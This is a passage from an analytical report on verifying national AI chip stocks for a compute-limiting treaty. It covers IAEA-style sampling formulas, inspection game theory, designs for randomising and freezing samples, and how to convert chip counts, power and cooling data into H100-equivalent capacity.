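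Ehinger and Johnson write that the IAEA always knew its measurements at Rokkasho would not be sensitive enough, so it added other safeguards. Inspectors planned to check the material in process about every ten days and to use near-real-time accountancy, in which they draw up frequent balances from measurements taken while the plant runs. They installed more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. They also arranged short-notice visits and set up an on-site laboratory. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority says the IAEA and Japan have run the laboratory jointly since 2005.

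Inspectors also looked for shared errors before the plant opened. The plant makes its first high-accuracy measurement of the dissolved fuel in a single tank, where the amount of liquid is calculated from air pressure in submerged tubes. During testing, air collected under sheaths around the tubes and distorted the readings. This could have affected every batch, so the IAEA had the operator cut the sheaths away, at great cost.

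More frequent balances reduce σ because less plutonium passes through the plant in each period. Miller calculated that weekly inventories would be enough to detect the sudden loss of one significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so inspectors must rely on less certain measurements of material still in the pipes and tanks.

Slow losses are harder to catch. Bonner and colleagues simulated a year of monthly balances in which an operator removed 0.3σ each month. Testing each month separately caught the operator 7 per cent of the time. Tests that kept a running total of small excesses raised this to 74 per cent when the plant had a large stock and little new input. Most of the error then came from measuring the stock, and it tended to cancel because one month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. With a smaller stock, more of the error came from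 measurements of input and output that shared a calibration, and no practical test caught the operator more than 13 per cent of the time.

It is hard to say how far cameras and other safeguards make up for this, because, as Bonner and colleagues note, their probability of detection is hard to quantify. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, 190 kilograms of plutonium leaked from a pipe over about eight months before anyone noticed. Lyman points out that the operator had described its near-real-time accountancy as fully operational, although the leak did first show up in the plant's accounts. A later study, announced in the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), concluded that the IAEA still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time. The project campaigns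 against the spread of reprocessing, but its conclusion is consistent with the IAEA authors' figures.

Rokkasho has yet to provide a full test. *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that the plant's completion has been delayed repeatedly. The industry association JAIF says Japan recovered no additional plutonium from reprocessing in 2025.

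Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects that inspectors can count and identify. At a Japanese fuel factory described by Lyman, about 69 kilograms of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994, much of it powder stuck inside the equipment. The operator had to spend $100 million cleaning and replacing equipment to bring the figure below 10 kilograms. Chips can't be lost in this way, and a complete inventory by serial number would avoid the kind of measurement error that limits accounting at Rokkasho. The 3.3σ limit applies when a verifier estimates the number of chips from sales revenue, electricity use or remote checks with uncertain error rates. Such estimates are unlikely ever to be accurate to 0.024 per cent, so detecting a diversion of 16,000 chips worldwide would require records of individual chips.

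## Deciding how many chips to inspect and which ones

A record for every chip helps a verifier only if the records are true, and no team of inspectors could examine all 1,000,000 chips in the invented state every few months. They can still detect a large diversion by checking a small random sample. If 16,000 chips are gone, inspectors who look for 143 chips chosen at random have a 90 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. They would have to look for 900,000 to have the same chance of discovering the loss of a single chip if they didn't know which one was gone.

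### How large a sample to draw

Suppose that M of the N chips on the register are bad, meaning that they are missing or that someone has tampered with them. An inspector who picks a chip at random has a chance of 1 − M/N of picking a good one. The chance of picking only good chips in n attempts is (1 − M/N)<sup>n</sup>. To find at least one bad chip with probability p, the inspector needs to bring this chance down to 1 − p, so the sample size is:

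n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

This formula lets inspectors pick the same chip twice, which makes little difference until the sample becomes a large part of the stock. For a single bad chip among a million, it gives the absurd answer of 2.3 million inspections. The IAEA's 1982 manual avoids this problem by starting from the bad items. Each one has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so all M stay out with a probability of about (1 − n/N)<sup>M</sup>. Setting this equal to 1 − p gives:

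n = N × (1 − (1 − p)<sup>1/M</sup>)

| Bad chips among 1,000,000 | First formula, p = 0.9 | IAEA formula, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 143 | 144 |
| 160 | 14,400 | 14,300 |
| 1 | 2.3 million | 900,000 |

An export agency that wants to detect the diversion of even one chip has to check nearly all of them, but a treaty verifier worried about a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run needs to check only about 0.014 per cent of the stock. A 90 per cent chance of detection takes about 2.3 × N / M inspections, where N is the number of chips in the stock and M is the number involved in the violation, as long as the inspections cover only a small part of the stock.

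The IAEA manual applies its formula to a fuel factory with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kilograms of uranium. A diverter who wanted 1,500 kilograms would have to empty 75 containers, and inspectors would need to check 470 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the emptied ones. The formula is an approximation, and Krieger and Burr evaluate its accuracy for the agency in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

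For planning purposes, the manual counts finding a single bad item as detection. This keeps samples small, but chips also go missing for innocent reasons, so one missing chip would prompt an inquiry but not prove a violation.

Inspectors may also examine a bad chip without noticing anything wrong. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates the chance of selecting a bad item from the chance of identifying it. If inspectors recognise only half of the bad chips they examine, M/N in the first formula halves, and the sample for 16,000 chips grows from 143 to 287.

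The chance of identifying a bad item depends on how the state cheats. A state diverting uranium can empty a few containers or take a little from many. Inspectors can tell that a container is empty by tipping it, but they need a precise measurement to detect a small loss. Bevill and colleagues describe how the IAEA calculates the detection probability for a range of such schemes and reports the lowest.

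Inspectors verifying chips would have the same problem with empty slots, decoys and genuine chips with altered software. If only a laboratory can recognise a good decoy, inspectors need to send it 143 chips to detect the presence of 16,000 decoys. Reading more serial numbers in the server rooms would not reduce that number.

### Two estimates from 2023

Shavit's design uses a version of the first formula to work out how many chips to inspect in each monitoring period. With M and N as above, the number is:

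s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (M/N) × (1 − e<sup>−rD</sup>))] × D/T

M is the number of chips that can complete the prohibited run in T days at full speed. D is the length of the monitoring period in days, and r is the average number of snapshots of its memory that a chip saves per day. An inspector learns nothing from a chip that took part in the run but saved no snapshot of it, so the formula multiplies M/N by 1 − e<sup>−rD</sup>, the chance that a chip saved at least one. With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, this chance is 95 per cent. The last factor, D/T, reduces the sample because a long run spans several monitoring periods, and inspectors have a chance to catch it in each.

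Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting each of several training runs within 30 days of its end, assuming the runs used H100s and lasted a year. The smallest run below is PaLM's, a Google language model from 2022, and the others are projections.

| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year, stock of 100,000 | Inspections a year, stock of 10 million |
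|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 412,000 | not possible | 58 |

Training more slowly on fewer chips would do little to help a state avoid detection, because the run would last through more rounds of inspection. Shavit found that making a run up to 100 times as long reduced the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for a shorter time would make detection more likely.

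To estimate how many inspectors a worldwide system would need, Shavit assumed a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP anywhere would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the system would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

In back-of-the-envelope calculations, Baker used a much larger stock of 2.5 billion chips and assumed that a violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. A 90 per cent chance of detection would then require 58,000 to 580,000 inspections a year. For comparison, Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year, in addition to 25,000 seals.

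Shavit's stock was meant to allow for several years of growth, but the world has already passed it. Ten million chips at three times the speed of an H100 are 30 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten's total, brought up to date with estimated sales to September 2026, is about 42 million. With this stock and Shavit's other assumptions, the results are:

| Training run to be caught | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
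|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 32,000 | 32 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 320,000 | 320 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty | 3.2 million | 3,200 |

The stock is measured in H100-equivalents and inspectors examine physical chips, but this doesn't affect the number of inspections needed. If every chip were three times as fast, the stock would contain a third as many chips and a violation would take a third as many, so M/N would be the same. As the stock grows, though, the number of inspections grows in proportion.

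An inspectorate of 320 people seems realistic, but one of 3,200 would have more than 11 times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year in more than 1,300 facilities. They also expect an AI inspectorate to struggle to keep its staff, because IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap would make it hard to keep people who interpret training records, but would matter less for those who find and check chips.

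Shavit guesses that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. In Shavit's design, the inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads its logs and looks for signs of tampering. States that don't want inspectors in their data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral site. An inspector who only read serial numbers could probably check many more than four chips a day, but would miss tampering.

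### Which chips to choose

The formulas assume that every chip has the same chance of selection, but an inspector looking for smugglers would prefer to start with suspicious buyers. Suppose that 3,000 of the invented state's chips are missing, and that 2,000 of those are among the 50,000 chips belonging to suspicious buyers. Inspecting 500 of these buyers' chips would reveal about 20 missing ones, while inspecting 500 from the whole stock would reveal one or two.

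However, targeted inspections are a poor way to estimate a national total. At the suspicious buyers, 4 per cent of the chips are missing. Applying that rate to the whole state would give 40,000 missing chips instead of 3,000. Finding no missing chips at those buyers would be just as misleading, because the inspections would not cover the other 950,000 chips. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose on-site inspections in response to anomalies, at a state's request or as routine visits to top-tier facilities. Their system would also need some random inspections to estimate a national total.

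With a simple random sample, inspectors can calculate the margin of error, and they have the same chance of detecting missing chips wherever those chips were taken from. But they would have to travel a lot, since a sample of 143 chips would take them to about 39 of the state's 40 facilities, often to inspect only three or four chips.

Inspectors can also stratify the sample by dividing the stock into groups and sampling each one. If the groups are facilities, they might check four chips at every site. Or they can sample in two stages, first choosing a few facilities at random and then choosing racks or chips within them. Two-stage sampling saves travel, but a state can exploit it. The table compares the three designs when 16,000 chips are missing, assuming that inspectors recognise every bad chip they examine.

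| Design, 160 inspections each | Chance of detection if 400 chips are missing from every facility | Chance if all 16,000 are missing from one facility |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 92% | 92% |
| Four chips at each of 40 facilities | 92% | 98% |
| 16 chips at each of 10 random facilities | 92% | 25% |

A state that expects the two-stage design would take all the chips from one facility and hope that inspectors go elsewhere. If inspectors picked a new random set of ten facilities every quarter, the chance of detection over a year would rise to 68 per cent. That is still well below 90 per cent, and some detections might come too late to stop the training run. For a treaty covering 40 large facilities, visiting all of them seems worth the extra travel.

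Even when inspectors visit every facility, they should not choose sample sizes as if the state would take all the chips from one place. For example, a state might have 40 facilities with 25,000 chips each. If it removes 16,000 chips from one facility, inspecting three chips there gives a 95 per cent chance of detecting the removal. But if it removes 400 chips from each facility instead, inspecting three chips at every facility, or 120 in total, gives only an 86 per cent chance of detecting any removal.

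The IAEA manual tries to prevent this by setting the sample in each group so that the total chance of missing the theft stays the same however the diverter divides it. Its example is a factory with seven groups of material, where it tests three ways of splitting a diversion of 1,500 kilograms of uranium. For all three, the diverter's chance of escaping detection is between 4.3 and 4.9 per cent, within the target of 5 per cent.

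The manual's result assumes that inspectors recognise every bad item they select. Bevill and colleagues show that the calculations are harder when inspectors use several instruments of differing accuracy. In their invented enrichment plant, the diverter's best plan is to take about 80 per cent of a significant quantity from enriched uranium and 20 per cent from depleted uranium. Inspectors would then have only an 11.2 per cent chance of detecting the theft. The best combined plan is never more likely to be detected than taking everything from the least protected group, since the diverter could always do that instead. A chip verifier should therefore test a sampling plan against cheating that combines different facilities, chip models and methods.

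Several companies could each lend a few chips to one prohibited run, so an audit of a single company would find a much smaller share of chips used in violations than is assumed in the formula. Shavit proposes monitoring all owners as if they were one, which requires more inspections and is probably practical only for the largest runs.

A state needs fewer fast chips than slow ones to commit a violation. Similarly, it needs fewer nuclear items when each contains more material, and *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines how variation in the amount per item affects plans that assume equal amounts. Under the IAEA manual, inspectors divide inspections among groups with different average contents roughly in proportion to the total material in each group. If a state has 500,000 H100s and 200,000 chips that are 2.5 times as fast, each group supplies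 half of the computing capacity, so each should get half of the inspections. A simple random sample would give the faster chips only 29 per cent.

### Chips that sit and move together

AI chips are usually installed in servers, often eight to a server, and an operator who wanted to divert them would probably take whole servers or racks. When one chip in a server is missing, the other seven are probably missing too, so checking all eight reveals little more than checking one. A sample of 144 chips is about the right size for detecting 16,000 missing chips. But if inspectors chose 18 servers at random and checked all eight chips in each, and the state had removed whole servers, the chance of detection would be only 25 per cent, the same as for checking 18 chips chosen separately.

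Correlation between chips in the same server increases the variance of an estimate of the total, just as correlated errors do. The 144 chips are equivalent to only 18 independent ones if the correlation is 1, and to 32 if it is 0.5. Inspectors can avoid most of this loss of precision by choosing chips individually from the register, because walking to another rack takes little effort once they are in the building.

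Grouping also makes estimates unstable when chips move. If an operator legitimately relocates a hall of 5,000 chips and updates the register a week late, the register lists all 5,000 in the wrong place for that week. Inspectors who check one hall at each facility will probably miss the error, but if they pick that hall, they will find none of the chips they ask for.

Even without grouping, a sample large enough to detect a violation is usually too small to estimate its size. With 16,000 chips missing, a random sample of 143 would usually contain between zero and five of them. Scaling those results up to the whole stock gives estimates from 0 to 35,000 missing chips. After finding a bad chip, inspectors would need a larger random sample to learn how many are missing.

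A verifier can combine random and targeted inspections. With a budget of 200 inspections, it could choose 143 chips at random and use the other 57 inspections on suspicious buyers. The random inspections would preserve the 90 per cent chance of detecting that chips are missing if 16,000 are, and the verifier would use only those results to estimate how many are missing. Alternatively, it could make suspicious buyers' chips ten times as likely to be chosen and give each one a tenth of the weight in the estimate.

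### What the inspected state will do

Manufacturers have long used random samples to control quality, but chip inspectors also have to allow for a country that may try to evade them. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes an inspection game as a situation in which the inspected party has a reason to break the rules and plans how to conceal the violation. The inspector has limited resources and has to choose a plan that works against the other side's best plan. *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) applies this approach to facilities that store many identical items, much like a warehouse of chips.

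Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out how high the detection probability has to be to deter a violation. Let g be what a state gains from a violation that nobody detects and c what it loses if inspectors catch it, both compared with obeying the treaty. On average, violating brings (1 − p) × g − p × c. A state that cares only about this average will obey if the result is negative, which means that:

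p > g / (g + c)

If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, a detection probability just over 50 per cent is enough to deter it. A 90 per cent probability is enough if the gain is less than nine times the loss. Nobody knows these values for an AI treaty, and a government that expected a decisive military advantage from a prohibited model might accept a 90 per cent risk of exposure.

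Raising the probability of detection further takes fairly few extra inspections, because doubling the sample squares the chance of escape. Making 286 inspections instead of 143 would raise the chance of detecting 16,000 missing chips from 90 to 99 per cent. That would deter a state whose possible gain was up to 99 times its possible loss. Detecting a violation half the size would also take twice as many inspections, so the parties have to decide whether to use extra inspections to be more certain of detection or to detect smaller violations.

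False alarms make deterrence harder because a state that may be accused even when it complies has less reason to comply. In Avenhaus's basic game with false alarms, where the inspector decides only whether to verify, the state will sometimes break the rules. The inspector can change this by always verifying and credibly announcing in advance how readily it will raise an alarm. If the announced rule is strict enough, complying becomes the state's best choice. This supports publishing a treaty's sample sizes and alarm rules and keeping only the choice of chips secret.

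Avenhaus also gives an example of what happens when inspections become predictable. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that fines from ticket inspections on public transport covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Inspectors checked passengers about as often as Avenhaus's model recommends, so the fines should have covered the cost. Avenhaus suggests they fell short partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

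### Keeping the sample honest

A random sample requires a complete list to draw from. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, an early game-theoretic study from the RAND Corporation, Dresher (1962) warned that a violator might tamper with the pool of items before inspectors sampled it. The state should hand over a dated copy of the chip register before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it could wait for the draw and then claim that a missing chip in the sample had been scrapped the week before.

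The state must not be able to predict which chips will be drawn, but it may not trust inspectors to choose at random. It might suspect them of rigging the sample to visit a military data centre. Both sides can instead contribute to the choice. Each picks a secret number and gives the other a sealed copy, or a digital fingerprint that fixes the number without revealing it. They then reveal both numbers, add them and use the sum to select chips from the register. Neither side can control the outcome if the other picks its number at random. If the state sees the inspectors' number and then refuses to reveal its own, that should count as refusing the inspection.

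Inspectors must give very little notice of which chips they will check, because a cheating state would need to return only the chips in the sample. If 16,000 of 1,000,000 chips are at a secret site and inspectors ask for 143, on average only two or three of the 143 will be absent, and a van could bring them back in an afternoon. Inspectors should therefore reach the facility before the sample is drawn, or at least give less notice than the drive from any plausible hiding place would take. Baker also recommends visits at random times.

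From the draw until the end of the inspection, no chips should enter or leave the facilities or move between rooms. Baker would post inspectors at the exits, and they could enforce this. Operators need to replace faulty hardware, so the freeze can last hours but probably not weeks. Inspecting several facilities at once could shorten the inspection and leave less time to move a chip from one site to another.

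An operator might also show the same chip twice under different serial numbers. Labels are easy to forge, but Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, where inspectors can read it electronically. Inspectors could also ping all the selected chips at the same moment. One chip could then respond as two only if the operator had copied the second chip's key, so some selected chips should also go to a laboratory. Numbered seals on inspected servers would help prevent double counting when inspectors count the chips in a room.

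### What a clean sample proves

Most inspections of a law-abiding state should find nothing wrong. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Attributes Sampling*, say that certifying legal behaviour is as important as detecting violations, especially in international affairs. Their chapter covers checks with a clear yes-or-no result, such as whether a chip is in its rack, and assumes that these checks raise no false alarms.

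If n random inspections find no bad chips, the inspectors can say with 95 per cent confidence that the share of bad chips is below about 3/n. This "rule of three" follows from the first sampling formula. If the bad share is x, the chance of finding no bad chips is (1 − x)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when x is approximately 3/n.

| Random inspections, all clean | 95% upper limit on the bad share | Upper limit among 1,000,000 chips |
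|---|---|---|
| 143 | 2.1% | 21,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 18,750 | 0.016% | 160 |

The limit for 143 inspections is 21,000 chips rather than 16,000 because it is calculated at 95 per cent confidence, while the sample was designed for 90. At 95 per cent confidence, if more than 21,000 chips were bad, a sample of 143 would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of being clean. Neither confidence level is the probability that the state has complied, which also depends on how likely a violation was before the inspections.

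A clean sample cannot show that there are no bad chips. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) makes the same point about inspecting shipments for pests, where sampling can show only that infestation is below a certain level, with a known level of confidence. The limit is also higher if inspectors sometimes fail to recognise bad chips. If they recognise half of the bad chips they inspect, it becomes 6/n.

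Physical samples can also test remote checks. Suppose that all of the million chips on the register answer a ping, and inspectors examine 3,000 of them at random and find that all are genuine. They can conclude that no more than about 1,000 of the million replies come from decoys. Inspectors could not have learned this from the pings alone, and inspecting every chip would have cost more than 300 times as much.

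These limits apply only to chips on the list, so they don't cover the 5,000 that the invented state bought from smugglers. To look for those, inspectors can use Baker's reverse check, picking chips at random in the server rooms and looking them up in the register. If the smuggled chips are spread through the 40 declared facilities, 300 such checks have about a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the chips are in a secret building, inspecting the declared facilities won't find them.

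## Converting a chip count into computing capacity

To work out a facility's computing capacity, inspectors need to know which AI chips it holds as well as how many. A facility with 20,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs has about half the capacity of one with 20,000 Nvidia H100s, while a facility with 20,000 Nvidia B300s has two and a half times the capacity of the H100 facility. A treaty that limits capacity therefore needs a rule for converting a list of chips into total capacity.

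### The sum and its three inputs

The verifier does one multiplication for each chip model and adds up the results:

capacity = sum over models of (number of chips × peak speed × share in working order)

Dividing by the peak speed of an H100 gives the total in H100-equivalents.

The number of chips depends on what counts as one chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two silicon dies in one package, so the standard node in *Ascend to Science* (2026) can be counted as four chips or eight dies. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, people in the industry who mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. An inspector who thought they meant superchips would count 100,000 B200s.

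Advertised peak speeds can also be double the usable peak. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some calculations but doesn't work for most tasks. The advertised 8-bit speed of an H100 is 3,958 TFLOP per second (a TFLOP is 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP), but the usable peak is 1,979.

The share in working order excludes broken chips but not idle ones, which can be numerous. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 155,410 chips which found that new scheduling software raised the share of Alibaba's chips allocated to jobs from 68 to 93 per cent. A state might also report working chips as broken to reduce its total. A cautious verifier would count every chip in full until an inspector had tested it or watched its destruction.

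### One facility in two number formats

AI chips can work with numbers 16, 8 or 4 bits long. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. The H100 reaches 989 TFLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 with 8-bit numbers. The B300 reaches about 5,000 with 8-bit numbers and 13,500 with 4-bit numbers. The Ascend 950DT reaches 1,000 with 8-bit numbers and 2,000 with 4-bit numbers.

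The table shows the computing capacity of an illustrative facility with 10,000 H100s (95 per cent of them working), 5,000 B300s (98 per cent) and 5,000 Ascend 950DTs (90 per cent). The chip speeds come from Epoch AI, and the B300's 8-bit speed is from Epoch AI's estimates for a data centre. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the table uses its 8-bit speed for both formats.

| Chip | Working chips | H100-equivalents per chip, 8-bit | Total, 8-bit | H100-equivalents per chip, 4-bit | Total, 4-bit |
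|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 9,500 | 1 | 9,500 | 1 | 9,500 |
| B300 | 4,900 | 2.5 | 12,250 | 6.8 | 33,320 |
| Ascend 950DT | 4,500 | 0.5 | 2,250 | 1.0 | 4,500 |
| Facility | 18,900 | | 24,000 | | 47,320 |

The total almost doubles although the chips are the same. The difference of 23,320 H100-equivalents is larger than the 16,000 chips in the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP example, so a disagreement about number formats could look like a violation or hide one.

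For limits on training, 8-bit speed is probably the best measure for now. Epoch AI uses it because, as far as its researchers know, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. Inference, which means running a finished model, often requires less precision, so 4-bit speed can be a better measure for it.

The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit speed matters less, because many chips, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8-bit, so their score relative to the H100 stays the same. The Ascend 910C is an exception because it has no 8-bit floating-point mode. Epoch AI compares the 16-bit speeds of the 910C and the H100, which gives the 910C twice the score it would get if 8-bit training were the standard for every chip.

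American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which reduces the effect of the number format by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at both 16 bits (989 × 16) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8). A B300 has a TPP of 40,000 at 8 bits and 54,000 at 4 bits, or 2.5 and 3.4 H100-equivalents. Counting each chip in the table at its highest TPP would give the facility about 28,400 H100-equivalents, 18 per cent more than the 8-bit total. MIRI's draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent as either 989 TFLOP per second at 16 bits or a TPP of 15,824, but this definition doesn't settle which format to use for a chip like the B300, whose TPP depends on the format.

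A limit on training compute also needs a rule for number formats. Scher and colleagues would count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation then counts as one operation instead of half, so developers can't halve their reported compute by using shorter numbers. But a cheater using 8-bit operations reaches the limit in half the time. The earlier example needed 16,000 chips at 16-bit speed, but 8,000 would be enough at 8-bit speed.

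### Memory can matter more than speed

A chip can calculate only as fast as data arrives from its memory. A standard model of chip performance, the roofline model, expresses this as:

attainable speed = the lower of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. Operations per byte is the number of calculations a task performs on each byte it reads. Training a model and reading a user's prompt involve many calculations per byte. Writing an answer involves far fewer, because the chip has to read the model's weights again and again.

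The H100's bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second, the Ascend 950DT's is 4 and the B300's is 8. On a task with 100 operations per byte, they can therefore reach 335, 400 and 800 TFLOP per second respectively. The Ascend chip counts as half an H100 in the 8-bit table, but it should be about 19 per cent faster than an H100 on this task if its software is equally good. If the verifier converted the illustrative facility's chips by bandwidth, the total would be about 26,700 H100-equivalents, close to the 8-bit figure, but the Ascend chips' share would rise from 9 to 20 per cent.

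Converting by speed also gives the same score to chips that suit different jobs. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 950 use the same silicon for calculation, but the 950PR, meant for reading prompts, has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has 4.

The choice of measure can also change national totals. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei used only memory made in China, the computing power it produced in 2028 would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's when measured by speed, but 3.2 per cent when measured by memory bandwidth. China would therefore have a reason to prefer a treaty that converts chips by speed, while the United States would have a reason to prefer one that uses bandwidth.

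Scher and colleagues choose speed as the main measure because they consider it more important than memory for training. But they also apply their monitoring threshold of 16 H100s to memory, which gives a limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Each Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes, so nine chips would exceed the memory limit, while it would take 32 to exceed the speed limit.

### Links between chips

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and must constantly exchange results. Suppose that each step of the run takes one second of calculation, after which every chip must send 50 gigabytes to the others. On a link of 100 gigabytes per second, sending the data would take half a second, so the chips would calculate for two-thirds of the time. On a link of 3 gigabytes per second, they would calculate for about 6 per cent of the time. In practice, developers reduce the delay by sending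 data while the chips are still calculating.

Inference needs much less communication between chips than training does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that dozens to low hundreds of well-connected chips can run a model efficiently, with very little traffic between groups. Ten separate halls of 2,000 chips may therefore serve as many users as one hall of 20,000 but be much worse at training a single large model. A verifier should record the size of the largest well-connected group as well as the total number of chips.

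Manufacturers' link speeds are hard to compare. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each B300 can send 900 gigabytes per second to the other chips in the rack, but only 100 to chips outside it. Huawei's upcoming SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 chips, each of which can send about 1,000 gigabytes per second into the network. Epoch AI notes that distant chips share parts of that network and may communicate much more slowly, and that Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to tell how much more slowly.

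The MIRI draft treats computers as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits (about 3 gigabytes) per second, roughly a thirtieth of what a single B300 can send outside its rack. This threshold is low enough to cover any ordinary training cluster, though it wouldn't prevent slow training over weaker links.

Software affects performance as well. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Counting the Ascend chips in H100-equivalents clearly overstated what DeepSeek could do with them. A treaty still shouldn't discount chips for poor software, because the software can improve without any new chips entering the country. In one test cited by Epoch AI, changing the program that ran a model on the same Nvidia rack raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens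 (pieces of text) per second per chip.

### Estimating capacity from power, cooling and building size

A verifier can check a declared total without a list of chips, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the building has to remove. The estimate starts with IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw:

IT power = total facility power / peak PUE

chips = IT power / IT power per chip

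H100-equivalents = chips × H100-equivalents per chip

Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a facility's maximum power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for others. IT power per chip includes the chip's share of the server and network, and for recent Nvidia systems it is about 1.74 times the chip's rated power. The verifier should use the maximum power the site can draw, because average consumption is typically only 60 to 80 per cent of that.

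If a data center's power supply is unknown, analysts can base their estimate on its cooling equipment instead. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans in satellite images and estimates each unit's cooling capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts under standard conversions.

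Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* applies several of these methods to a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI. A company filing lists about 440,000 Nvidia chips in three groups, with 830 megawatts of server power. Adding 14 per cent for other computing equipment gives 946 megawatts of IT power, or 2.15 kilowatts per chip. Each chip counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the site has about 1,112,000. The estimate from the cooling equipment alone was about 850 megawatts. At the same power per chip, that would be 1 million H100-equivalents, 10 per cent fewer than the figure based on the filing. The estimate from the gas turbines was about 900 megawatts.

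The result depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia with older Ascend chips gets only 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts. The table applies these ratios to 25 megawatts of IT power, about what an average facility in the invented state would need.

| Basis for the conversion | H100-equivalents per megawatt | H100-equivalents from 25 megawatts |
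|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (B200 and B300) | 1,175 | 29,400 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| Huawei Horinger (Ascend 910B and 910C) | 476 | 11,900 |

When the types of chip at a site are unknown, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* similarly converts OpenAI's disclosed megawatts using the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year. This is reasonable for a company that buys openly, but a state with smuggled chips could have a very different mix.

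Building size is a weaker guide. When better data, such as reported IT power or the number of racks, is unavailable, *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) estimates power by multiplying the floor area of the server rooms by a typical power density. At the density in Koopmanschap and Barten's example, a 25-megawatt facility needs 5,000 square metres. But a half-empty building looks the same from above as a full one. At Horinger, about 76 per cent of the racks are reportedly in use, and Epoch AI reduces its estimates to match.

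Power capacity doesn't set a strict upper limit on the number of chips either. Operators usually reserve some power for the extra cooling needed on hot days, and part of it goes unused in cooler months. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) proposes using batteries and adjusting cooling and workloads so that the same power connection can support more computing equipment. A state that did this would have more chips than the standard conversion from power to chips implies.

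### The margin of error, and how it adds up

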